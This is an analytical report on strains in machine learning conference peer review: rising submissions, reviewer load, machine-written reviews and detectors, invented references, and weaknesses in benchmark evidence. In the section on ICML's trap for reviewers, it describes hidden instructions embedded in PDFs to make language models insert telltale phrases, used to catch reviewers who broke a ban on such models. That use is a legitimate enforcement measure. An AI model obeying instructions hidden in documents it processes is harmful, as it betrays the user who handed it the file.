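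For 2026, NeurIPS has designed a trial with more control over what reviewers do. Reviewers who agree to take part will have their papers randomly divided into those they review without help, those for which they can use a language model freely, and those for which they follow structured guidance in using it. They will use the model inside OpenReview, so the organizers can record every exchange. Area chairs will assess the reviews without knowing which condition each came from, but the outcome will still depend on their judgment, and they tend to prefer longer reviews.

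### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a paper don't need these ratings, because they know what a good reviewer should find. Medical researchers have used this design for decades. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which researchers invented a manuscript with known flaws, had reviewers assess it and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to get better ratings, but the relation was loose. So ratings partly reflect a reviewer's ability to find errors, along with things like the review's length.

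Dudík and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. It seems to be the field's only test of this kind with human reviewers.

One in 79 is about 1.3%. If the reviews were independent, the 95% interval would run from almost zero to about 7%. A paper usually has several reviewers, so the chance that at least one notices the flaw is higher. With four reviewers, it is 5% if each has a 1.3% chance and 25% if each has a 7% chance.

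These calculations apply only to flaws like the one in the experiment. Reviewers are more likely to notice a missing comparison than a wrong step in a long proof, so a different flaw could have given a very different result. A reviewer may also have noticed the flaw but left it out of the review because other problems seemed more serious. The result doesn't show that reviewers miss 99% of all errors, and some committees in the 2021 duplicate trial did catch incorrect proofs. But it is a good reason not to assume that several people reading a paper will usually catch a serious error.

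Such tests are probably scarce partly because they are awkward to run at a real conference. Organizers can't insert errors into submissions without harming those papers' chances of acceptance. They could submit a fake paper, but it would take up the time of unpaid reviewers, who could not know about the test in advance.

Machine reviewers are much easier to test. In the experiment with the 79 reviews, GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, could identify certain flaws, and newer models presumably find more. AAAI, another large AI conference, provided machine-written reviews alongside human ones in 2026. In a large survey, participants preferred the machine reviews on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors, but thought they were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors. The survey again measured people's impressions of reviews, not how many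 known errors the reviews found.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried to change the writing of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions without changing the science. They gave a language model each paper along with a machine-written review and had it rewrite the paper. Machine reviewers scored the new versions 0.45 points higher on average. Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as stylistic, but a rewrite that responds to a review might also make a paper's claims clearer or more modest.

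The machine reviewers also gave higher scores than human reviewers did. The average was 7.3 for those built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for those built on Anthropic's Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores aren't a standard of correctness, so the low correlation doesn't prove the machine reviewers wrong. Scoring the same results higher when they are better written is a more serious problem, because a machine reviewer could then be good at finding errors and still misjudge the paper overall.

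### From caught errors to false claims

The number of accepted papers that are wrong depends on how many submissions were wrong as well as on the share of errors reviewers catch. An outsider therefore could not work it out from a detection rate alone, even a precise one from a large planted-error trial.

Suppose a share *f* of submissions contain a serious error, and reviewers catch and reject a share *d* of these. If the flawed papers they miss are as likely to be accepted as sound ones, the share of accepted papers with a serious error is *f*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *fd*). If reviewers catch half of the flawed papers, this share is under 3% when 5% of submissions are flawed, but 25% when 40% are. If they catch only 5%, review barely lowers the share, from 40% of submissions to 39% of accepted papers.

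Experiments with planted errors can't measure *f*, because the experimenter decides how many errors to plant. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than real ones, which have already escaped the authors' own checks. Trials on names, labels and discussion are even less useful for estimating *f*. They can show that an author's famous employer or a note about an earlier rejection changes scores, but a biased reviewer may still reject a false paper that an unbiased one accepts. Estimating how many accepted papers are wrong requires checking the claims in a sample of them.

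## Reviewer load and machine-written reviews: the conferences' own records

Submissions have multiplied since the last duplicate-review experiment in 2021, and many reviewers have started using language models. The organizers' records partly show whether reviewers examine papers less closely as a result.

### Counting the submissions

| Conference | Submissions | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
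| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | official |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 9,122 | official |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | official, main track only |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 30,709 | second-hand |
| ICML 2026 | 26,600 | from a paper co-written by two conference officers |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | official |
| ICLR 2027 | about 60,000 | unofficial |

The 2025 figure comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), which cites the Japanese research institute RIKEN. If the 2026 figure is right, submissions to NeurIPS grew by 42% in one year and are now 18 times as numerous as in 2014.

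Sources disagree about how many papers were submitted to ICML 2026, probably because they count at different stages. Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher, puts the number at over 33,000 in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a post on his blog argmin. A list of accepted papers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes submission numbers as high as about 34,800, so Recht's figure may include entries that authors opened but never completed. Su and colleagues count 26,600 valid submissions. *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* (Voss, 2026) reports that the study of ICML's two rules on language models covered 24,661 papers. Presumably, ICML desk-rejected the other 2,000 or so valid submissions or their authors withdrew them early.

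Hiemstra (2026) reports in a social media post that ICLR 2027 received 60,000 submissions, and shares another researcher's claim that this is more than in all earlier years combined. The claim is plausible. The accompanying table ends in 55,972, which looks like a running total because it is close to 55,638, the sum of Huang's 36,113 papers for 2017 to 2025 and the 19,525 for 2026. ICLR does not appear to have published its own figure.

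### How much each reviewer does

ICLR reports that 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, an average of 4.2 each. At NeurIPS in 2014, 1,474 reviewers produced about 6,000 scores, an average of 4.1 each. The organizers have kept up with submissions by recruiting. In 2025, NeurIPS had 13 times as many papers as in 2014 and 14 times as many reviewers. The number of papers per area chair fell from 18 to 13.

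The load on senior area chairs, however, has grown. Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, puts it at roughly 80 papers each at NeurIPS 2024. In 2025 there were 199 senior area chairs for 21,575 papers, or about 108 each. Zhong argues that with so many papers, they rely on the review scores.

A reviewer's yearly load may also have grown, because three very large conferences now draw on overlapping groups of reviewers. None of them publishes how many reviews one person writes for all three.

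There is little evidence on how long a review takes, and NeurIPS no longer asks. Arbuzov and colleagues assume two hours per review and three reviews per paper, which comes to 184,000 hours for NeurIPS 2026. At two hours per review, the average ICLR 2026 reviewer would have spent a little over eight hours in total. But two hours is Arbuzov and colleagues' working figure for a review "done properly", so the real average could well be lower. Nobody has shown that reviewers now spend less time on each paper, though it is plausible.

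At four reviews per paper, 60,000 papers at ICLR 2027 will need 240,000 reviews. The 2026 reviewers would have to write 13 each, or ICLR would have to find about 57,000 reviewers to keep the average at 4.2 reviews per person.

### From more papers to weaker checks

Growth in submissions is a problem because conferences can't find four willing experts for every additional paper. The ICLR chairs write that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough qualified people to review everything, and that researchers early in their careers may not recognize common mistakes in experimental design. Organizers therefore have to lower the requirements for reviewers or give experts more papers. So far they have mostly recruited more widely. The NeurIPS chairs report that they had to take more area chairs from self-nominations in 2025, so more area chairs were new to the job. For ICLR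 2027, one accepted paper at any of 25 conferences and journals, including robotics and computer vision venues, is enough to qualify as a reviewer.

A larger pool of reviewers is also harder to match to papers. NeurIPS now gets papers on subjects from statistical physics to psychology, and some new topics have hardly any established experts. Bidding used to help, but some researchers formed collusion rings to review each other's papers favorably, and others set up fake reviewer accounts. So in 2025 the NeurIPS chairs relied less on bids and more on OpenReview's automatic matching, which they say probably introduced its own noise. A mismatched reviewer can still comment on the writing and ask for another experiment, but is less likely to notice that a proof misuses a theorem.

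Tired reviewers may also stop arguing. The NeurIPS chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or were critical in the private discussion. Anyone who reads the higher score in the published review would think the authors had answered the objection. Area chairs also sometimes found serious problems that all the reviewers had missed, and NeurIPS rejected those papers despite their high ratings. The NeurIPS chairs don't report how often either happened.

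Some researchers also suspect that conferences reject good papers for lack of space, since accepted papers usually get a place at the meeting. Zhong cites public complaints by two senior area chairs at NeurIPS about pressure to reject papers for this reason. The NeurIPS chairs reply that they accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, comfortably fewer than the venue could hold, and that space played a "negligible role". Both accounts could be true, because the chairs had told senior area chairs about the limit, and some of them may have rejected borderline papers in anticipation. Rejecting sound papers does not let false ones in, but it adds to reviewers' load when authors submit the same papers to the next conference.

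The 2025 acceptance rate of 24.5% was close to that of earlier years, and the chairs believe their standards held steady. But if weaker papers make up a growing share of submissions, accepting the same percentage means lowering standards. The ICLR chairs write that much of the recent growth across the field comes from papers with no author qualified to review. At ICLR 2026, these were about a fifth of submissions. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of them and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with authors on the program committee.

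### How many reviews a machine wrote

Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a language model had written some of the reviews of his ICLR 2026 submission, and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, responded, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram classified 15,899 of 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written.

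Pangram benefits commercially from a striking number, but false positives probably don't explain much of it. The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, who used the same detector, cite internal and external audits that found a false positive rate below 0.1%. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag fewer than 80 of 75,800 human reviews. The audits may not apply equally well to reviews, which are short and formulaic. A bigger problem is that the detector can only identify whether a model wrote the text, not whether a model judged the paper. A reviewer who reads a paper closely and has a model turn rough notes into prose might get the same label as one who never opened the paper.

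ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models in 2026 as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so the 21% figure isn't the share of reviewers who broke the rules. The organizers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely machine-written. They told area chairs to treat this as one sign of a poor review, much like extreme brevity. In their first statement on the problem, the organizers had said that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could lose their own submissions. They haven't published how many reviews the two detectors flagged.

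Baumann and colleagues used Pangram's labels to compare fully machine-written reviews with the others. They converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then measured how similar reviews of different papers were. The average similarity was slightly higher among fully machine-written reviews (0.486) than among the others (0.467), where 1 would mean identical. The difference was much larger when they generated their own machine reviews for 60 of the papers, partly because these reviews kept reusing stock questions, which show little about whether the reviewer examined the paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the reviews that Anthropic's Claude wrote for 22% of the papers, while no phrase from the conference's own reviews appeared for more than 1%.

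Baumann and colleagues also found that machine-written reviews' scores were less closely related to ICLR's decisions than human scores were, across 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time, but the higher average machine score only 71% of the time. Part of this gap may come from averaging, since most of these papers probably had several human reviews and only one machine-written one. Area chairs may also have given less weight to reviews that the organizers had flagged, which would have limited the damage.

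A language model can also give the same paper different scores in repeated reviews. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model gave the same score all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. This is a strict test, because one different score is enough for a paper to count as inconsistent.

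### ICML's trap for reviewers

In 2026, ICML banned some of its reviewers from using language models. To enforce the ban, it hid instructions in the PDFs it sent out for language models to include certain phrases in their reviews. The organizers checked every flagged review by hand, about 800 according to Recht, or around 1% of all reviews. They then desk-rejected 497 papers by the reviewers responsible.

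The trap could catch only reviewers who gave the whole file to a model and left the telltale phrases in the review. It therefore missed most of the reviewers who later admitted in a survey to using a language model under the ban. Many of them may have used one only to understand a passage. Zhong expects the method to work less well as more reviewers learn about it.

### Invented references

Language models sometimes make up references, and an invented reference is much easier to verify than a suspicion about writing style. For its 2026 round, ICLR used software that extracted every reference from a submission and looked it up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper, so an area chair and then the program chairs checked each flagged reference. At least three people looked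 at a flagged paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions in all that year, but it hasn't said how many had invented references.

GPTZero, another company that sells detection software, had found over 50 hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions by December 2025, and Voss reports that several human reviewers had missed them. Semafor mentions hundreds of apparently hallucinated citations at another AI conference, which it doesn't name but was probably NeurIPS 2025. Invented references are more troubling in accepted papers than in submissions, because the whole committee has passed them.

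An invented reference suggests that the authors did not read their own text carefully, though it does not make the paper's main result false. A reviewer can discover one in a minute, but the conferences don't ask reviewers to look up every citation. Reviewers who miss one probably did not compare the paper closely with the earlier work it cites. They may still have studied its experiments carefully.

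Invented references are an unusually visible example of a wider problem. Su and colleagues point out that polished language is a less reliable sign of a good paper than it used to be. The ICLR chairs write that people who can't verify a paper's main claims can now produce "paper-shaped objects" with AI. Reviewers could once reject a careless paper quickly because it looked careless. If it now looks as polished as a good one, they have to examine its content, which takes longer.

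### The leak at ICLR 2026

A flaw in OpenReview leaked names, which put reviewers under pressure to change their scores and disrupted ICLR's 2026 decisions. The flaw had existed since the start of the rebuttal period, about three weeks before someone used it to collect the names. ICLR learned of it on 27 November 2025.

The organizers could not tell which score changes were honest, so they froze the discussion and returned every score to its value before the rebuttals. They also gave each paper a new area chair, who had to read the discussion so far and estimate how it would have ended without the interruption. ICLR gave the new area chairs considerably more time.

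After the decisions, the organizers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years, and they concluded that the approach had worked. This suggests that the new area chairs relied on the reviews about as much as their predecessors had, but it doesn't show whether they judged the unfinished arguments correctly. A low final score on an ICLR 2026 paper therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer rejected the authors' reply, because the organizers may have erased a later increase.

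### Why steady agreement is only partly reassuring

The NeurIPS experiments found no rise in disagreement between committees from 2014 to 2021, although submissions grew more than fivefold, and Huang found no clear rise at ICLR up to 2025. Disagreement should have risen if more submissions had made review much more arbitrary, so this is good evidence that growth does not automatically make decisions noisier. But NeurIPS has grown more than threefold since 2021, and Huang's data do not cover ICLR 2026 or 2027.

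Committees can also agree just as often while checking less. If neither 2021 committee had checked the proofs that only one of them found to be wrong, both might have accepted those papers, and they would have disagreed less often. Machine-written reviews could have a similar effect, because two committees that rely on the same model may raise the same generic questions and so agree more often without learning more about the paper.

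In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewing became more reliable but less accurate when they added a "presentation" effect, such as fluent prose and polished figures, that impresses every reviewer but isn't part of a paper's quality. A second committee then accepted 56% of the papers the first had accepted, up from about 50%. The acceptance rate for papers whose quality placed them just below the top 3% but within the top 10% fell from 75% to 66%. Arbuzov and colleagues chose the size of the presentation effect themselves, so these percentages aren't estimates for any real conference. The simulation shows only that judgment can get worse while the disagreement rate stays stable or even falls.

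### Making authors review, and limiting what they submit

The most common response to the growth in submissions is to make authors share the work of reviewing. ICML 2026 required a reciprocal reviewer for each paper and also required anyone with four or more submissions to serve as a reviewer or in another role (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). At ICLR 2027, authors with three or more papers must review at least six, and those who don't finish in time may lose their own submissions.

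The reviewing duty may not supply enough reviews. At ICLR, one qualified author of each paper must sign up for at least three reviews, but papers with no qualified author are exempt. If a fifth of submissions are exempt, as in 2026, and each of the rest supplies a different reviewer who does the minimum, the duty yields 2.4 reviews per submission, but ICLR collected about four in 2026. The requirement for prolific authors adds some reviews, but an author with ten papers still has to do only six, while those papers need about forty.

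Zhong objects that compulsory reviewing hurts the quality of reviews, because some reviewers contributed one specialized component to a paper and are poorly suited to judging other papers, and those who don't want the job will do the minimum. The penalties apply only in extreme cases, so a reviewer who asks for "more experiments" on every paper won't trigger them. NeurIPS rejected 11 papers in 2025 because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, and the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 that year.

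ICLR also limits submissions for 2027. An author may be on at most 20 papers, and at most one of those may lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR desk-rejects their papers at random until they comply. The chairs admit that the policy could hurt established researchers from other fields, and that it gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on papers they did not work on.

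These limits could not have saved much work in 2026. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had over 20 papers. About 40% of the papers without a qualified reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, had authors with several such papers, and the rule would have blocked only some of those. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the new-author rule similarly blocked 3.6% of papers and saved about 4% of reviewing hours. The blocked papers in the simulation were about as good as the rest, but ICLR's acceptance rates suggest that they are weaker on average, so the rule may improve the pool of submissions more than the simulation indicates. The ICLR chairs also expected many more such papers in 2027.

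Zhong doubts that stricter limits would help, because authors could take names off their papers. At ICLR 2025 the most prolific author was on 42 submissions, but nobody was first author on more than seven. Many of the 42 papers would presumably have been submitted anyway with one name fewer. arXiv, where researchers post papers without peer review, has also capped submissions per author. It still received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though there might have been even more without the cap.

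ICML has instead tried to discourage authors from dividing one project into many papers. If an author submits several related papers, each must cite and discuss the others, and ICML can reject everything the authors submitted that year if they break this rule. The ICLR chairs also mention experiments elsewhere, such as a two-stage process at AAAI and several new mechanisms at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

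### Paying for reviews, and reading fewer papers in full

Zhong proposes to reward reviewers with a currency called OpenReview Points, valid at all the major conferences. An ordinary review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Reviewers could spend five points to skip an assignment or 100 on free registration. Authors whose paper is a close case could spend 50 on an additional expert, who would receive those points. In 2026, ICML gave free registration to its top 25% of reviewers, a small step in this direction.

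A currency would let organizers reward or penalize behavior too minor for a desk rejection, but deciding which reviews deserve points is difficult. Goldberg and colleagues found that evaluators preferred artificially padded reviews and that authors preferred favorable ones, so a system built on their ratings could reward reviews for being long or favorable. Su and colleagues warn that reviewers may also prioritize speed or reputation. Rewarding reviewers for finding real errors would avoid some of these problems, but someone would have to confirm the errors.

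Arbuzov and colleagues propose keeping submissions open but no longer giving every paper a full review. An AI system would first turn back papers with basic faults. Authors whose papers passed would then rank short summaries of the remaining papers in sets of ten, and only the top 30% of all submissions would get three full reviews. In their simulation this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission, compared with six today. Reviewers of the finalists would have to check whether the evidence supports the claims in the summary. That would concentrate scrutiny on the papers most likely to appear, which is attractive if the aim is to keep false claims out. But the simulation measures agreement with readers' shared opinion, not correctness, and it leaves out authors who game the rankings. No conference has tried the full design.

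Conferences are also trying to catch faults before submission. ICML planned to give authors language-model feedback on their drafts in 2026. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues) announces something similar for ICLR. If such tools find real errors, they would help even when reviewers are overworked, though authors could also use them just to make papers look better.

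### Recht's case against repair

Recht considers these problems "unfixable without a dramatic teardown". In his view, every new rule makes writing and reviewing papers more of a chore, so people hand more of the work to language models. The rules also turn reviewing into a routine, which is what language models imitate best. When organizers hide text in papers as a trap, reviewers will learn to search for it before they upload a file, and the organizers will need another rule. Recht contrasts this with the small program committees of the past, whose members met in person and discussed every paper.

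Recht also summarizes Mel Andrews's argument, which separates the complaint that peer review is unpaid work, unfairly shared, from the complaint that it fails to weed out invalid papers. Language models could relieve the burden, but Andrews argues that they can't fix the second problem because what they write is true only by accident. Recht does not fully endorse this argument, and it seems too strong as a claim about checking papers. If a model points to a wrong step in a proof and a person can confirm the mistake, the model has been useful, however it found the mistake.

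Recht is persuasive about the arms race, and the reviewers who ignored ICML's ban fit his account. It is less clear that rules cause people to delegate, since reviewers might use language models just as much under a simple system to save time. His claim that the process is "already meaningless" also goes too far. The 2021 committees agreed considerably more often than they would have by chance, though nobody knows how much of that agreement reflects correctness. ICLR's mechanical search for invented references also found real faults in papers.

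Recht suggests that a solution may have to arise from "spontaneous order" but does not describe one. One version already under discussion would abolish peer review and let readers decide a paper's worth through their attention on social media and code-sharing sites. Su and colleagues reject this because an average reader can't reliably evaluate every new paper without some filter. A popular paper might get more scrutiny under such a system than four reviewers could give it, but most papers would probably get none.

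## Benchmark gains as proof, and what re-examining accepted papers found

Someone has to recheck accepted papers to find out how many are wrong. In most machine learning papers, that means checking a table of scores. The authors run their new method on one or more benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare its scores with those of named competing methods. If the new method scores higher, they offer this as proof that it works.

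According to Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, government funders introduced benchmarking after the 1980s slump in the field known as the "AI winter", because they wanted a better idea of what their grants were buying. Benchmarking has since become the main way of evaluating machine learning research.

### What influential papers emphasize

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, shows how strong the norm is. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 line by line, and recorded each quality of the research that a sentence presented as desirable.

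| Quality | Share of papers that emphasize it |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

The two most common virtues on the list, performance and generalization, were both mostly about benchmark scores. Performance typically meant a better score than earlier work on some dataset. Generalization mostly meant good scores on several datasets, and authors rarely explained why they had picked those datasets or why the results should hold anywhere else.

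Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any potential negative effects of the work, one mentioned the possibility, and one discussed it. Every paper in the sample predates the compulsory field on societal impact in the 2021 NeurIPS review form, and the share of papers that mention negative effects is surely higher now. The sample is also not typical, because Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose highly cited papers to see what the field rewards. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed, but their disagreements could hardly reduce the 96% figure to a minority. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) sorts values into ten categories, which again include performance and novelty, along with societal implications.

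There is less evidence about reviewers than about what authors write. Birhane and colleagues note that some reviewers regard a state-of-the-art result as a necessary contribution, which is consistent with ICLR's advice to its reviewers not to insist on one. Reviewers also commonly ask for more comparisons. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study that breaks reviews down into individual criticisms, uses "no comparison with baseline X" as its first example of one. The example doesn't measure how common the criticism is, though anyone who has read a few ICLR reviews will recognize it.

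### A few datasets carry most of the results

Researchers who want to compare methods have to use the same datasets, so some concentration is inevitable. Koch and colleagues measured how much there was, using Papers With Code, a website that catalogued which papers used which datasets. They looked at 133 research communities, each working on a task such as face recognition, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each. Economists use the same statistic for income inequality. If *n* is the number of datasets, *x*ᵢ the number of times researchers used dataset *i*, and *x̄* the average, then

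G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

Koch and colleagues multiply this by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. The result is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. In 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60. A community with five datasets would get about that score if researchers had used them 58, 20, 10, 7 and 5 times. Concentration rose between 2015 and 2020, but less clearly, if at all, in research on language.

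Across the whole site, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses that could be traced. Many research communities also tested their systems on datasets made for other tasks. For example, only 7.5% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for image generation.

Two other studies found much the same. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined, and that in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that over half of the papers using a public dataset use at least one of the five most popular in their field.

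Results are easy to compare when thousands of researchers use the same benchmark, but with so many of them trying to get a higher score, some will succeed by luck.

### How twenty tries produce a gain from nothing

Suppose a team invents twenty variants of a method, all exactly as good as an existing method. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, which can come from the random values used to start training. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The team reports only the variant with the highest score.

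On average, a single variant would show no gain. But the highest of *n* scores exceeds the true value by an average of

σ ∫ *z* · *n* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from it falls below *z*. For *n* = 20 this comes to 1.87σ. If σ is half a percentage point, the paper will announce an expected improvement of 0.93 points, and all of it is error.

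| Variants tried | Expected apparent gain | With σ = 0.5 points | Chance of beating an equally good rival measured once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.58 points | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.93 points | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 1.25 points | 99% |

The last column follows from the number of scores. With twenty variants and one rival, there are 21 scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so the rival scores highest one time in 21.

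A significance test won't help if it doesn't account for the nineteen discarded variants. At the usual 5% level, a useless variant has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than the rival's true score. With twenty, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

This can happen without anyone cheating. Twenty teams could each test one variant, and the nineteen with disappointing results could move on without publishing. The one paper that reaches the reviewers would look the same as in the first case, and its authors would not know about the other teams.

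The example is a worst case, because the variants don't differ at all in true quality. Suppose instead that their true quality varies with the same standard deviation as the error. The winner will then appear to lead the average variant by 2.64σ, and half of that lead will be real. Variants tested on the same questions also share part of their error, which shrinks the spurious gain. The winner's lead usually comes from both luck and merit, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much is due to each.

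One remedy is for the team to pick its winner on one set of data and then measure it once on another, which makes the expected gain from luck zero. Reviewers often ask for results on one more benchmark, and this request has some value as a check because the expected gain from luck is also zero if the authors run the variant they already chose. It has much less value if they try twenty new variants on the extra benchmark. Another remedy is to give the rival twenty tries as well. Its best score then rises by 1.87σ too, and the gap disappears.

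Readers also need to know how large the error is, and often they can't tell. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduce language model benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The figure may be different for papers that introduce methods. But if a benchmark's designers don't report how much its scores vary, its users have no obvious number to reuse.

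### What a benchmark score stands for

A benchmark gain can be real and still not support the claim based on it. Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, so they have a term, construct validity, for how well a test supports such a claim. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to language models. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon it is meant to measure is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match with the correct answer. A model could get a high score because it reasons well or because it has seen very similar problems before.

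The review began with 46,114 papers from six conferences, including ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS from 2018 to 2024. Keyword searches, a language model and finally human readers narrowed these down to 445 papers with a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered a list of questions about each paper. All of these papers had passed peer review, so the answers show what reviewers were willing to accept.

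About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they wanted to measure. Almost half of those definitions (47.8%), such as that of "harmlessness", were contested, meaning that other researchers define the phenomenon differently or that no clear definition exists. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. About a third compared models with a human baseline, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

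The choice of questions can also mislead. 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers. Over 42% of the benchmarks took at least some items from earlier benchmarks, which risks leakage, also called contamination. If the test questions were in a model's training data, the model may be repeating memorized answers.

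The experts agreed only moderately with each other. On 46 papers that two people coded, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is similar to the agreement among the annotators in the study of values. The percentages are therefore less exact than their decimals suggest, but the general picture seems reliable because few of them come anywhere near 100.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two standard checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. Scores on tests of the same ability should agree with each other (the convergent check) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (the discriminant check). If scores on a "reasoning" benchmark track scores on general knowledge tests as closely as they track scores on other reasoning tests, a high score is poor evidence of reasoning in particular.

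### When other researchers reran the comparison

Several researchers have gone back to well-known papers and rerun the comparisons. The largest effort described in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) was in deep reinforcement learning. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues re-evaluated more than 16 high-profile papers that were up to six years old. They concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements their authors had claimed. The re-evaluation won an award, but by then other groups had spent years building on reported gains, some of which were not real.

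The problem with a reported gain is often the baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with. In 2024, one group proposed a new optimizer, an algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and reported that it beat the widely used one. Another researcher, Jordan, found that the group had tuned the old optimizer badly. A poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look good for the same reason that giving the new method twenty tries does, because the new method has had more chances to get a high score. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar complaint about recent claims for training language models with reinforcement learning, which they thought relied on incorrect baseline scores.

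Award-winning papers have also been challenged. In 2022, ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to "Privacy for Free", which claimed that condensing a dataset into a few artificial examples let people train good models while protecting privacy. Carlini and colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and that a standard technique was better. They also objected that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result it was supposed to establish, a flaw that a reviewer could in principle have noticed without running any experiments.

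Another prize-winning ICML paper, from 2023, presented a method that sets its own learning rate. Orabona argued that the paper's core contribution was eight years old. That dispute is about novelty, and the theorem can be true whether or not Orabona is right.

Errors can also spread to later papers. An influential 2020 OpenAI paper on summarizing text included a formula for how far a model's answers drift when it generates several and keeps the best. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a model is pushed too hard toward a high reward. The formula turned out to give a loose upper bound on the drift, not its exact value. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether this changes the later results.

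Sometimes a paper's conclusion is wrong even though its experiments are sound. A widely discussed group of papers, one in *Nature* and several at conferences, predicted that generative models would degrade quickly as they trained on the output of earlier models. Gerstgrasser and others pointed out that these experiments discarded all the original human data at each step. When they kept that data and added the synthetic data to it, the models degraded little or not at all. Repeating the original experiments would not have exposed the problem, which was an assumption about how people will train future models.

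Several accepted defenses of models against attack have likewise failed when other researchers tested them.

These cases don't show how often accepted papers have such problems, because researchers re-examine a paper when they suspect something, and a paper that passes is less likely to be written about. Schaeffer and colleagues are also not neutral, since Orabona and Gerstgrasser are among the co-authors and the paper cites critiques that Schaeffer wrote. They acknowledge that each story probably has another side. The cases do show that an award from one of these conferences doesn't guarantee that anyone compared the method with a properly tuned rival.

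### Counting errors with a language model

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used random samples to estimate the rate of objective mistakes in accepted papers. The samples comprised 1,600 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, 500 NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025, and 400 TMLR papers. OpenAI's GPT-5 searched them for mistakes such as wrong formulas, invalid proof steps or numbers that don't match the text, then made a second pass to remove findings it judged false. The model was instructed to ignore novelty, writing quality and experimental design.

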